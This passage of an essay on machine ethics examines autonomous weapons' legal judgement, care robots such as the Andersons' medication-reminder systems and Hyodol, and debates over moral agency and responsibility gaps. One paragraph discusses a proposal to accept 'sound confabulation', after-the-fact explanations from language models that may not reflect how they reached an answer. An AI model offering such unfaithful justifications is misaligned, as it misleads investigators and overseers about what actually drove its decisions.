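A good test of a model's legal judgement would use pairs of cases that differ in one detail. In some pairs, the detail would matter legally, such as whether a launcher is loaded or whether a man has thrown away his rifle, and the model's answer should change. In other pairs, only the nationality of the civilians or the order of the sentences would differ, and the answer should stay the same. Testers would have to leave out cases on which experienced military lawyers disagree. They would also have to check that the model's answer controls the weapon, because a model can write a correct legal opinion while another part of the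 software fires the weapon.

### Fewer judgements in an empty sea

An army can also choose to use the weapon in places where the law requires fewer judgements. On open sea where the only vessels are enemy warships, there are no houses or roadside diggers, and proportionality hardly matters because no civilians are nearby. The software mainly has to distinguish a warship from other vessels, which is much easier than distinguishing a fighter from a farmer. It should also not attack surrendered ships or sailors in the water.

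The Vincennes was also at sea, in the Persian Gulf, when it shot down the airliner. Even at sea, a commander may wrongly believe that an area is free of civilians, and ships and aircraft can enter it later. Limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time reduces this danger more reliably than a moral capacity would. In a town, civilians are present however short the time limit, so a weapon would most need good judgement where it is hardest to provide.

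### The four questions, answered for weapons

Nobody has shown that any weapon in use has functional morality on the high reading. On the low reading, a missile defence system that protects a town and reliably does not fire at airliners has functional morality, but the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia did not.

If the Ukrainian findings are right, that drone, unlike one with target lock, made the kind of choice described in question 1 when its software picked a target near people who were sheltering.

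The answer to question 2 appears to be no for the self-targeting drones that investigators have examined, whose code listed the kinds of object to attack. A list of targets doesn't represent a bystander as a reason to hold fire. Armies keep most of their software secret, so other weapons may do better. For Arkin's governor the answer is partly yes, much as it is for the Munich planner for cars, because the governor counts expected civilian deaths against an attack. But people rank the targets for it, and it protects hospitals and cemeteries because they are on a list.

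On question 3, the governor responds to civilians in places its designers never listed, as long as the sensors recognise them as civilians. It does not respond to a surrender it has not been set up to recognise, or to a funeral in an unmarked field. No public evidence shows that weapons in use do even this well.

In the cases investigators have documented, ordinary precautions would have helped more than moral software. Three people in Zaporizhzhia would probably still be alive if the drone's operators had not sent it to a petrol station in a city. Limits on area, time and type of target can make some weapons acceptable without any moral capacity. Where such limits don't work, as in a town with fighters among its residents, the practical alternative is a person who watches the target and can still call off the attack.

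Arkin's claim could still be right, and researchers could test it using recordings of real patrols, including surrenders, ambushes and farmers with long tools. They could show the same recordings to trained soldiers and to the software, then count how often each would have attacked someone protected by law. To include the effects of fear and fatigue, they would also need the decisions that soldiers made on the original patrols. If the software made fewer unlawful attacks than the soldiers in towns as well as at sea, the case for keeping a person in the loop would have to rest on something other than accuracy.

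## What do robots in nursing and care decide?

Most of a care robot's moral choices are small, but it makes them about the same person every day. It seldom has to act within a second, as a driverless car or an armed robot may. If an old man refuses his tablets at ten o'clock, the robot can usually ask again at eleven or message a nurse.

Robohub asked its readers about one such choice. Annie, an elderly woman living at home, has a robot whose main duty is to keep her safe and well, and she refuses her prescribed medicine. If the robot accepts her refusal, she may become ill. If it keeps reminding her, it becomes a nuisance. If it tells her daughter, it passes on something that Annie may want to keep private.

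Other choices involve the same values. If Annie has not moved for an hour, she may have fallen or she may be asleep. The robot could tell which if it monitored her constantly, but then she would never be alone. If she asks for a third glass of wine, fetching it respects her wishes but may harm her health.

The harm in such cases often builds up slowly. One unwanted reminder is trivial, but ten a day for a year may make Annie feel like a child in her own home. Missing her blood pressure tablets for months may lead to a stroke, though missing one hardly matters. There is usually time to ask Annie, her doctor or her family what they want, but a robot that rings her daughter about every missed tablet also intrudes on her privacy.

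### Teaching a program when to accept a refusal

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have made the clearest attempt to build functional morality into a care robot. One of their first programs, Jeremy, added up the pleasure and displeasure that an action would probably cause. Misselhorn explains in *Machine Ethics in Care* that they came to doubt this approach because it neglects fairness. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it. Ross thought people settle conflicts between duties by intuition, but a program needs a rule for settling them.

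*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents a prototype adviser on medical ethics that deals with a single dilemma. A patient refuses treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user scores each option on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong fulfilment.

Misselhorn gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. The patient understands the consequences, and the likely complications are not very serious.

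| Option | Respect for autonomy | Avoiding harm | Providing benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try to persuade the patient | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding up the scores gives 0 for accepting the patient's decision and 1 for trying to persuade him, so by this measure the health worker should keep trying. Many ethicists would disagree, because the patient has made an informed decision about his own body. Giving autonomy more weight would fix this case, but the Andersons showed that no set of fixed weights captures how the duties interact.

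MedEthEx learns thresholds from ethicists' verdicts. It starts with a rule that fits every case, including the wrong answers, and narrows the rule until only the right answers fit. A handful of verdicts produced a rule that also gave the correct answer for the rest of the 18 possible combinations of scores. The rule is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a large benefit.

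The religious patient's refusal is fully autonomous, so the rule is to accept it. If he had refused because he wrongly believed that the antibiotic was addictive, accepting would score only +1 for autonomy. Since he might suffer complications, the health worker should then try again. MedEthEx weighs the moral features of a case only after a person has recognised them, in this case by finding out why the patient is refusing and entering the score.

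*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later adviser that covers a wider range of clinical dilemmas. Its developers trained it on hospital cases, using the same three principles.

### A robot that gives reminders

The Andersons then put a learned rule into Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how it can walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk and send an e-mail to an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer first enters five things:

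- when the patient should take the medicine
- the greatest harm that missing it could do
- how long that harm would take to occur
- the greatest benefit the medicine could bring
- how long it would take for that benefit to be lost

The robot uses these entries to calculate how strongly each duty applies as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding becomes better than staying silent, and e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

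Anderson and Anderson give the exact rule for notifying in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. The robot scores notifying and staying silent on each duty, then subtracts the second score from the first. It notifies the overseer if the difference is at least 1 for avoiding harm or at least 3 for benefit. It may also notify when doing so has no large disadvantage on any duty, as when a patient has asked it to tell the nurse.

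In the first case below, which comes from their paper, somebody will come to harm without the medicine. The other two use invented scores.

| Effect of missing the medicine | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient comes to harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| The patient loses a small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | Stay silent |
| The patient loses a large benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

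Autonomy plays no part in the first two conditions, so the robot would report the religious patient as soon as harm threatened, however carefully he had thought about his refusal. MedEthEx would instead advise a nurse to accept his decision. Reporting him can be defended because the robot forces nothing on him and the overseer can still respect his refusal, but this leaves the hardest part of the judgement to a person.

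Misselhorn sees the robot as better than devices that always call the doctor after three refusals, since it can treat a heart drug differently from a vitamin pill. However, if a patient keeps refusing, the doctor's five entries already determine when the robot will send its e-mail. A pillbox with an alarm set for that time would do much the same. With the rule, though, the doctor enters medical facts and the program works out the timing in the same way for every medicine.

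The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute on a robot with more actions to choose from. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports on a simulated and a real version. In their earlier slides, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), the robot can charge its battery, remind, engage a patient, warn, notify or look for a task. It scores all six actions on seven duties, which include keeping its commitments, staying ready for work and preventing the patient from lying still for too long. In one example, when a reminder is due, reminding scores +1 for keeping commitments and −1 for readiness, charging scores the reverse, and the rule selects reminding.

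Such a robot can also justify a decision by citing the part of the rule that determined it and the cases from which the program learned that part. A nurse who disagrees then knows which verdict to dispute.

ETHEL, the Andersons' most ambitious robot, exists only in a story. It works in a care home and reminds a resident to take a medicine that makes him more comfortable. He is talking to someone and says he will take it later, which ETHEL accepts. When ETHEL reminds him again, he will soon be in pain, and he ignores the reminder, so ETHEL tells a nurse. A real robot would first have to work out whether he had refused, postponed or not heard, which is difficult in a noisy day room.

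### Testing the rules on ethicists

GenEth, the program that produced the rule for notifying, helps ethicists develop such rules for any field. It has an ethicist describe a case, name the features that matter and say which action is right, rather than starting with a fixed list of duties. If two cases have identical scores on those features but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale.

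In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested their program with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases (88 per cent), and a majority agreed with the program on every question.

The result is weaker than the figure suggests. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. GenEth had also been trained on the cases in 60 per cent of the questions. Those questions mainly tested whether other ethicists shared the verdicts used to train the program, not whether its rule worked for new cases. Guessing between two actions would produce about 50 per cent agreement.

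The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons built MedEthEx. The Andersons think an autonomous machine is unlikely to handle that question because it is sensitive. They also suggest that the ethicists would agree more if the questions pointed out the ethical features more clearly. That is probably true, but a robot at a bedside has to find those features without such help.

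### Whose values should a home robot follow?

Misselhorn objects to the Andersons' reliance on ethicists. Reasonable people weigh autonomy, health and privacy differently, and she sees no reason why experts should decide how a competent old woman lives at home. She also finds the three duties too coarse. They don't distinguish physical health from mental well-being, for instance, and they leave out dignity and privacy. The learned rule also treats everyone alike, whatever their values.

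In Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot. Design and Implementation*, she proposes a module that learns each user's priorities:

1. Researchers interview people who need care to find out which values matter to them.
2. They write scenarios in which these values conflict, such as whether the robot should send medical data to a hospital, which may protect a person's health but reduces her privacy.
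3. Engineers turn the scenarios into software.
4. Each new user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the robot builds a profile of her values.
5. The robot adjusts the profile as she comments on its decisions. In her later article, Misselhorn adds that the user must be able to overrule it at any time.

Suppose two women have each been sitting still for an hour. One is afraid of lying on the floor with nobody to help her, so her robot asks straight away whether she is all right. The other hates being disturbed and has accepted some risk, so her robot waits longer and asks quietly. Both robots use the same software, which can respond to each woman's preferences without determining whose are right.

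The proposal is for people who are physically frail but mentally able, and who live at home. It is not meant for care homes, where one robot serves many people, or for cars, which endanger people other than their owners. Even at home, a problem arises if a woman sets her profile while her mind is clear and becomes confused two years later. If the robot keeps following her old wishes, it may leave her in danger, but if it stops, it has to judge her competence, which is harder than anything in the scenarios. Misselhorn also worries about old people who ask for little because they feel useless. She wants researchers to discuss this in focus groups, but a robot that learns from such people would still learn to offer them little.

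Misselhorn's module is still a design. She contrasts it with the Utilibot project, whose designer wanted a robot to protect its user's health by continuously measuring vital signs such as pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The robot might detect a heart attack early, but Misselhorn points out that the project does not address whether so much monitoring is compatible with the user's privacy. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* would accept care robots with language models only if the model runs locally and offline, with encryption. This would protect a user's conversations, although the robot would still need some connection to call for help.

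### Which robots do hospitals and families use?

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* found 48 machines with explicit ethics in the research literature up to 2020, though some were only designs. The robots that hospitals and families use were developed differently and do narrower jobs. Misselhorn wrote in 2024 that no all-round care robot was on the market.

| Machine | What the software decides | What people decide |
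|---|---|---|
| Delivery robots (Moxi, Nurabot) | Which way to go and when to wait | What to deliver, and all treatment |
| Lifting aid (Hug) | Almost nothing | Whether, when and how to move someone |
| Companion doll (Hyodol) | What to say and when to send an alert | Whether to visit |
| Telephone agents (Hippocratic AI) | What to ask and when to involve a nurse | Diagnosis and treatment |

Moxi, a wheeled delivery robot with one arm, carries medicines, laboratory samples and supplies around hospitals. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, reported more than a million deliveries in over 25 American hospitals by early 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn tested its Nurabot, which does similar work, at a hospital in Taichung in 2025. Foxconn estimates that Nurabot could reduce nurses' workload by up to 30 per cent. These robots make small moral choices in corridors, such as whether to wait for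 someone on crutches, but they don't decide who needs a medicine.

Hug, a lifting robot made by the Japanese company Fuji, helps a person stand up or move from a bed to a wheelchair while a carer operates it. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese care home that was trying it out, and the staff soon stopped using it because wheeling it between rooms took too long. Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo have built a humanoid, AIREC, that can roll a person over in bed. In 2025 it was still a prototype, and its lead researcher did not expect it to be ready for care work before about 2030.

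**Companion robots** have been tested in better trials. Paro, a furry robotic seal, responds to touch and voices. Australian researchers led by Wendy Moyle studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. Some received Paro, some received the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one, but the working seal was not clearly better at reducing agitation, so a soft toy may be enough for that purpose.

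Hyodol, a South Korean doll that talks using a language model, comes closer to the Andersons' robot. By 2025 local authorities had given more than 10,000 of the dolls to old people living alone. The doll reminds its owner to take medicine and alerts a care worker if it detects no movement for a long time. A fixed waiting time is easy to understand and check, but it is the same for someone who dreads a fall and someone who wants to be left in peace. Misselhorn's module would take that difference into account.

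**Telephone agents** have no body. The American company Hippocratic AI sells language-model agents that phone patients before an operation, after they leave hospital or to check on a chronic illness. The company said in late 2025 that its agents had had more than 100 million interactions with patients. It says the agents do not diagnose or prescribe, and that they pass worrying answers to a human.

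WellSpan, an American health system, had an agent phone almost 1,900 patients due for bowel cancer screening. About 18 per cent of the Spanish speakers agreed to receive a home test, compared with 7 per cent of the English speakers. This suggests that an agent that speaks a patient's language can reach people a hospital might otherwise miss. No nurses made calls for comparison, so the result does not show that the agent did better than a nurse would have.

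Even when staff make the diagnosis, these agents have to decide whether to involve a nurse if a man says he is "a bit short of breath, but no worse than usual". Involving one every time would waste the time the calls are meant to save, but missing the one serious case could be fatal. The nurse can correct the decision only if she hears about the call.

### The four questions, answered for care robots

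Several care machines in use have functional morality on the low reading, since they can deliver medicine safely or alert a care worker in time. The Andersons' reminder robot comes closer to meeting the high reading than any machine in use, but it is a prototype and does so for only one task.

The answer to question 1 depends on the machine. Telephone agents and companion dolls decide when to involve someone, without a person approving each decision. Delivery robots make such decisions only incidentally, and a lifting aid operated by a carer makes hardly any.

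The Andersons' robot has a stronger case on question 2 than the Munich planner for cars or Arkin's governor for weapons, because it represents respect for autonomy as a separate reason that can count against an action. But it scores autonomy from simple signals such as "refused medication", so it cannot distinguish a refusal based on religious conviction from one based on a misunderstanding. A language model might be able to. Testers could check this, as with weapons, by using pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's reason for refusing.

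Within its narrow task, the reminder robot can respond to harm, benefit and autonomy in cases nobody listed, because its rule covers combinations of them that no ethicist judged. It cannot respond to a new kind of consideration, such as a visitor who would overhear the reminder, until somebody adds it. Makers of commercial care robots have published little that would show whether their products can respond to such features in unlisted cases.

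Ordinary design would mostly have worked as well as moral reasoning. A well-timed alarm can replace much of the reminder robot's reasoning, and there is usually time in care to ask the patient or a nurse. But this depends on whether a nurse is free to respond, and no published trial seems to have compared a robot that always calls a nurse with one that decides for itself how to handle a patient's refusal.

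No machine in use can properly be called a "robotic nurse". Moxi and Nurabot do a porter's work, and Hyodol provides company and can raise an alarm. The telephone agents come nearest, because phoning patients and listening for signs of trouble is part of nursing. But they cannot examine a wound or help someone out of bed, and they are supposed to hand anything serious to a human nurse.

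## Does it matter that the machine has no mind and cannot be blamed?

If a nurse ignores a patient's call for help, her colleagues can blame her, and she may feel ashamed. A care robot that fails to answer the same call feels nothing, and blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a broken lift. Some philosophers conclude that a machine cannot act morally at all. Others think it can, but worry that when a machine causes harm there may be nobody to blame.

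### Is the right behaviour enough?

*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes two rival views of what makes something a moral agent. The functionalist view requires only that it behave and react in certain ways, while the standard view also requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness.

The best-known functionalists are the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, who proposed three criteria for agency in 2004:

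- **Interactivity:** the agent and its environment act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the agent can change its own state without an immediate outside cause.
- **Adaptability:** the agent can change how it does this in the light of experience.

An agent that interacts with its surroundings, acts by itself and adapts is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Whether something meets these three conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which features an observer includes in the description. During a single journey, a driverless car whose software stays the same between updates interacts with traffic and acts by itself but doesn't adapt. The whole fleet does adapt over a year, as the company studies its crashes and changes its software. But that larger system includes the company's engineers, so it isn't an example of a moral agent without a mind.

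Floridi and Sanders call their position "mind-less morality". *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later restatement, allows for moral agents that have no free will, mental states or responsibility. Such an agent can be a source of evil without deserving blame, and people can respond by reprogramming it. Floridi and Sanders also argue that nobody has direct access to anyone else's mind. We treat other people as moral agents because of what they say and do, and functionalists see no reason to require more of a machine.

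DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good*, agrees that decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them, but sets stricter conditions. A moral machine must have a body through which it affects the world, learn from its mistakes, show empathy, and aim at the good. By empathy she means recognising that others have thoughts and needs of their own, so that the robot would rush to help a toddler but not a magazine rack. When she wrote, no machine came close to meeting all four conditions.

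A functionalist machine can also learn its morality. *Artificial Moral Cognition* (Howard and Muntean) proposes a machine that finds patterns in data about human behaviour instead of following rules. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (Muntean and Howard, 2016) describes a simple version that learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. Like a driverless car trained on recordings of human drivers, such a machine may learn people's bad habits.

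Misselhorn requires more than suitable behaviour but less than a conscious mind. She starts from a standard account of action, going back to the philosopher David Hume, in which a person acts for a reason when a belief and a desire together cause the action. For example, a nurse brings a patient's tablets because she wants him to stay well and believes the tablets will help. Misselhorn argues that a machine can have internal states that play a similar role without any feeling, and calls them quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A reminder robot might speak because it has stored the information that a patient has missed a dose and its scoring rule counts the resulting harm against staying silent.

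This account fits the high reading of functional morality, because it depends on what happens inside the machine. An autopilot, for example, has no quasi-desire for its passengers' safety. But Misselhorn does not think a machine with such states is responsible for what it does, since responsibility requires free will and real intentions.

### Why others require a mind

Deborah Johnson, a leading defender of the standard view, distinguishes action from behaviour. All behaviour has causes, but an action also comes from the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions. She argues that a computer has none of these, so nothing it does is an action in this sense. She adds that a machine has only the purposes its designers gave it and remains a human product however independently it runs.

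Her point about designers seems to prove too much. Children get their genes and much of their upbringing from their parents, but this doesn't prevent them from becoming moral agents. A defender of the standard view could reply that children can grow up to question what their parents taught them. A cash machine can't do this, but the reply wouldn't rule out moral agency for a future machine that could revise its own principles.

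Other defenders of the standard view think moral judgement needs feelings such as compassion, or that blame is pointless if the wrongdoer cannot feel remorse. The argument from compassion is weaker, because a machine may be able to detect suffering without feeling compassion, just as a fall detector doesn't have to know what a broken hip feels like. Remorse is harder to replace. Arkin's guilt number can switch off a robot's weapons, but it cannot make the robot's apology sincere, and a victim who wants an apology usually wants the other person to be sorry.

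The lack of a mind matters in care even when nothing goes wrong. Misselhorn distinguishes trust from reliance. Someone who trusts a friend feels betrayed if the friend fails her, while someone who relies on an alarm clock is only disappointed if it fails. Misselhorn thinks people should speak of relying on moral machines rather than trusting them. An old woman living alone can rely on a companion doll to raise the alarm. But however well the doll talks, it cannot care whether she is all right, if she wants that too.

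### Can a weapon kill for the right reasons?

Many objections to autonomous weapons would disappear if the weapons became accurate enough. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser were dissatisfied with such objections and looked for ones that did not depend on the current state of technology. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they argued that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes make moral mistakes. They also argued that even a weapon that always chose as well as a good soldier would not choose for the right reasons.

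Suppose a racist joins an army fighting a just war. He kills only lawful targets, but he does it because he hates their ethnic group. Many people would object to sending him into battle, even if a decent soldier would have shot the same men. They would also be uneasy about a sociopath who followed every order but was indifferent to moral reasons. Purves and his co-authors think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, since it cannot take anything as a reason the way people do.

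They think that such a weapon's lack of right reasons always counts against using it, but that a large enough improvement in behaviour could outweigh this. They concede that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be better in that respect than an ordinary one.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* rejects the argument against these weapons as unsound.

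Part of the unease about the racist soldier is probably about what he will do next. He may shoot a prisoner when nobody is watching, whereas a soldier who cares about civilians will also protect them in situations his orders don't cover. Engineers could reduce this worry about a machine by testing it in many cases its designers had not listed, as question 3 of the four-question test requires. The argument about reasons must then rest on any unease that remains once we are confident that the machine will behave well. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a soldier or a machine kills a combatant.

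The argument is weaker still for cars. Hardly anyone minds whether a bus driver brakes out of concern for pedestrians or fear of losing his licence, as long as he brakes reliably.

### Could there be a moral agent without consciousness?

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that none of four capacities usually thought necessary for moral agency requires consciousness, by which she means felt experience. She thus challenges the standard view, but her requirements for moral agency are more demanding than Floridi and Sanders's.

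- **Intentional action.** Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, but the belief can lead someone to pack her passport for a trip to Zurich.
- **Moral concepts.** People can recognise and reason about someone else's pain without feeling it.
- **Responding to moral reasons.** Suppose a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to notice this, count it against that route and go another way, and none of these steps depends on a feeling.
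- **Moral understanding.** A man can understand why the way women are treated at work matters morally without having experienced it.

The people in these examples have all felt *something*, though. Perhaps a being needs at least a little experience of pain to understand why hurting others is wrong. Semler answers that it may be enough to know that pain is bad and how it affects people. She admits that this is partly speculation, because nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness.

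She also replies to Purves and his co-authors. If the difficulty is that nobody can write morality down as rules, the problem lies in one way of programming machines, not in their lack of consciousness. This reply is more persuasive now than it would have been in 2015, because many current systems learn from examples.

Semler thinks a machine with all four capacities could deserve blame even if it felt nothing. But she excludes cash machines and simple chatbots, and expects real artificial moral agents to take a long time to develop. Her argument therefore doesn't give us anyone to blame for the harm that today's cars and drones do.

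### Machines that respond to reasons

Engineers can try to make a machine respond to reasons without settling whether it could ever have a mind. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may stand in its way, or fall into the water and drown unless it rescues them. The robot works as follows:

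1. It registers morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person in the water".
2. A rule links each fact to an obligation, such as rescuing that person or not pushing anyone off the bridge.
3. If the robot cannot meet two obligations at once, it follows the one with the higher rank.
4. Separate parts of the software make its movements comply with that obligation.
5. If it gets a case wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which reason it should have acted on, and it adds or reorders a rule.

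In the first tests, the robot learned its reasons from this feedback and acted on them. The judge was a simple program, so the tests did not show what would happen if several people disagreed about a case.

An engineer can see which fact made the robot start a rescue, so the robot comes closer to acting for a reason than one that adds up penalties whose sources nobody can trace. But a fixed ranking can lead to bad decisions. If rescuing people ranks above not pushing them, the robot might push one person into dangerous water for a 5 per cent chance of saving another. Dargasz discusses the criticism that her approach neglects consequences and their probabilities.

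Language models have no such list of reasons to inspect, so in *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes judging them by ten functional criteria, including agreement with widely accepted moral principles, sensitivity to context, and corrigibility (whether people can correct the system). He assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks only whether they behave enough like human moral agents for people to use them. His examples involve a driverless public bus, and he reports that even ChatGPT-4o, a much older model than today's, handled them impressively.

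Brophy's standard for explanations is the most doubtful part of his argument. Because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, he accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", a justification that makes moral sense even if the model composed it afterwards. This may satisfy a passenger who wants to know whether the bus's decision was defensible, but it is little use to a crash investigator, who has to find out what made the bus turn.

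### A different question

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about moral agency has become too confused to help anyone decide what to do with real machines. Writers use the term in different senses and often disagree less than they think. Behdadi and Munthe would rather ask how and to what extent people should include machines in practices that normally involve moral agents, such as holding one another responsible. People might share responsibility with a machine as members of a team, or treat it like a dog trained for a particular job.

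A hospital, for example, has to decide whether a nurse becomes responsible for a patient as soon as a robot sends her an alert. The answer depends on how reliably the alerts arrive and whether she has time to read them, not on whether the robot has beliefs.

This approach has its own difficulty, which Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. Any criterion that excludes machines may also exclude some people, and widening it to include everybody may let in machines that don't belong. If only those who can explain their decisions counted, a language model might qualify while a man who had lost his speech after a stroke did not.

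### When is nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. We usually hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can no longer predict its behaviour, so it is unfair to blame them for it.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, developed the best-known version of this argument for weapons. In Misselhorn's summary, a gap arises when a weapon breaks the legal or moral rules of war and three conditions hold:

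1. Nobody intentionally programmed it to do so.
2. Nobody could have foreseen that using it would have this result.
3. Nobody had control over it once it was operating.

The weapon cannot be responsible either, so nobody is. Sparrow rejects such weapons because he thinks someone must always be answerable for deaths in war.

If the Ukrainian findings are right, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia met the third condition, because it had no antenna and nobody could call it back. It did not meet the second, because its operators sent it to an ordinary petrol station in a city, where anyone could have foreseen that civilians might die. There was therefore no responsibility gap, although it may be impossible to identify the people who gave the order and bring them to court.

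A gap in responsibility is more plausible if an army sends a well-tested weapon to attack trucks on a military road and it hits an ambulance because of a fault no test had revealed. Even then, the commander may have known that some errors were likely. If such weapons pick a wrong target once in 1,000 flights, an army that launches 2,000 of them should expect about two wrong attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. The commander could not have known which ambulance the weapon would hit, but he is responsible for accepting that risk. Test results may be a poor guide to error rates at the front, but launching the weapon without a good estimate would usually be reckless, and people can blame him for that.

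The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street is a harder case. Nobody programmed the car to drag anyone, and nobody was controlling it. Its engineers could hardly have foreseen that another driver would throw her into the taxi's path. But they could have foreseen that an injured person might end up under a car, and written a rule to keep the car still. It seems fairer to judge the company by whether it could have foreseen this general kind of harm than by whether it could have foreseen the exact events, because its job is to plan for accidents.

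American prosecutors punished Cruise for a false report about the crash, not for the missing rule. In November 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators the false report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Purves and his co-authors mention a reverse problem, the "merit gap", in which there may be nobody to praise if a weapon behaves admirably. This seems much less serious to them, and they wonder whether people treat praise and blame differently or are inconsistent about machines.

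### Can people share the blame or accept it in advance?

One reply to the argument about responsibility gaps is that designers, manufacturers, commanders and users share responsibility for what a machine does. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that people set the goals of near-future autonomous weapons. It quotes the view that responsibility belongs to the system as a whole, not just to its machine components.

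But each person's share of the blame may be very small. Floridi and Sanders point out that teams write software, often using ready-made components of uncertain quality, and that other people alter it later. Suppose a sensor supplier, a programmer and a tester each make a minor mistake, and the combination kills someone. Perhaps none of the three deserves much blame. It makes more sense to blame their company, if it had no good way of catching such combinations.

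MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol. In each case, we deputise an agent we do not then directly control, and law and morality already regulate such relationships. The comparison works well for the decision to deploy, since a commander who sends an untrained soldier or an untested robot is at fault. It works less well after deployment, because a court can try a well-trained soldier who disobeys orders and shoots a prisoner, but it cannot try a robot.

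The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person could agree beforehand to take responsibility, as the operator does in Arkin's checklist. Behdadi and Munthe see a problem with this if blame is something people deserve for what they have done. A father who agrees to pay for a window his daughter breaks does not become guilty of breaking it. Misselhorn adds that it seems unfair for a user to take full responsibility by pressing a button, when the programmers did more to determine how the machine acts. The agreement can still be useful, because it establishes who must investigate, explain and pay. An officer who knows that his name is on the form may also be more careful.

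The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that engineers build military robots to interpret human blame and respond appropriately, since the robots will sometimes make mistakes. This would serve one purpose of blame, preventing the same mistake from happening again. But a victim's family may want someone who knew better to answer for the death, which a robot cannot do by updating its software.

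### What British law does about cars

A law can assign duties and costs without deciding who deserves moral blame. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving vehicle behaves. Some of these vehicles will need a user-in-charge, a person who can take over the driving. While the car is driving itself, this person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but still has other duties, such as making sure it is insured. If the car signals that the user-in-charge must take over, they have a limited time to do so before their immunity ends. A licensed operator has to oversee any vehicle without a user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi.

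Regulators can fine a company or suspend its authorisation, and it is a crime to withhold safety information from them or falsify it. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Someone injured like the Cruise victim would not have to work out which programmer made the mistake. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

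If everyone involved had been careful and a driverless car still killed somebody, the insurer would pay but nobody would deserve blame. This may be acceptable, since people already accept that some road deaths are nobody's fault, for example when a healthy driver has a first heart attack at the wheel.

No comparable scheme covers weapons. International law makes a state responsible for its army's unlawful attacks, but the families in Zaporizhzhia have no insurer to claim from and little prospect of payment from Russia.

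### Why a supervisor may not close the gap

Misselhorn doubts that having a person supervise a machine, or approve each of its actions, always ensures that there is somebody to hold responsible. Few people can watch a machine attentively for hours and then intervene within seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a surprised supervisor might need to react.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was careless, but Uber shared responsibility for the crash because it had given her the tedious job of watching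 a car that mostly drove itself.

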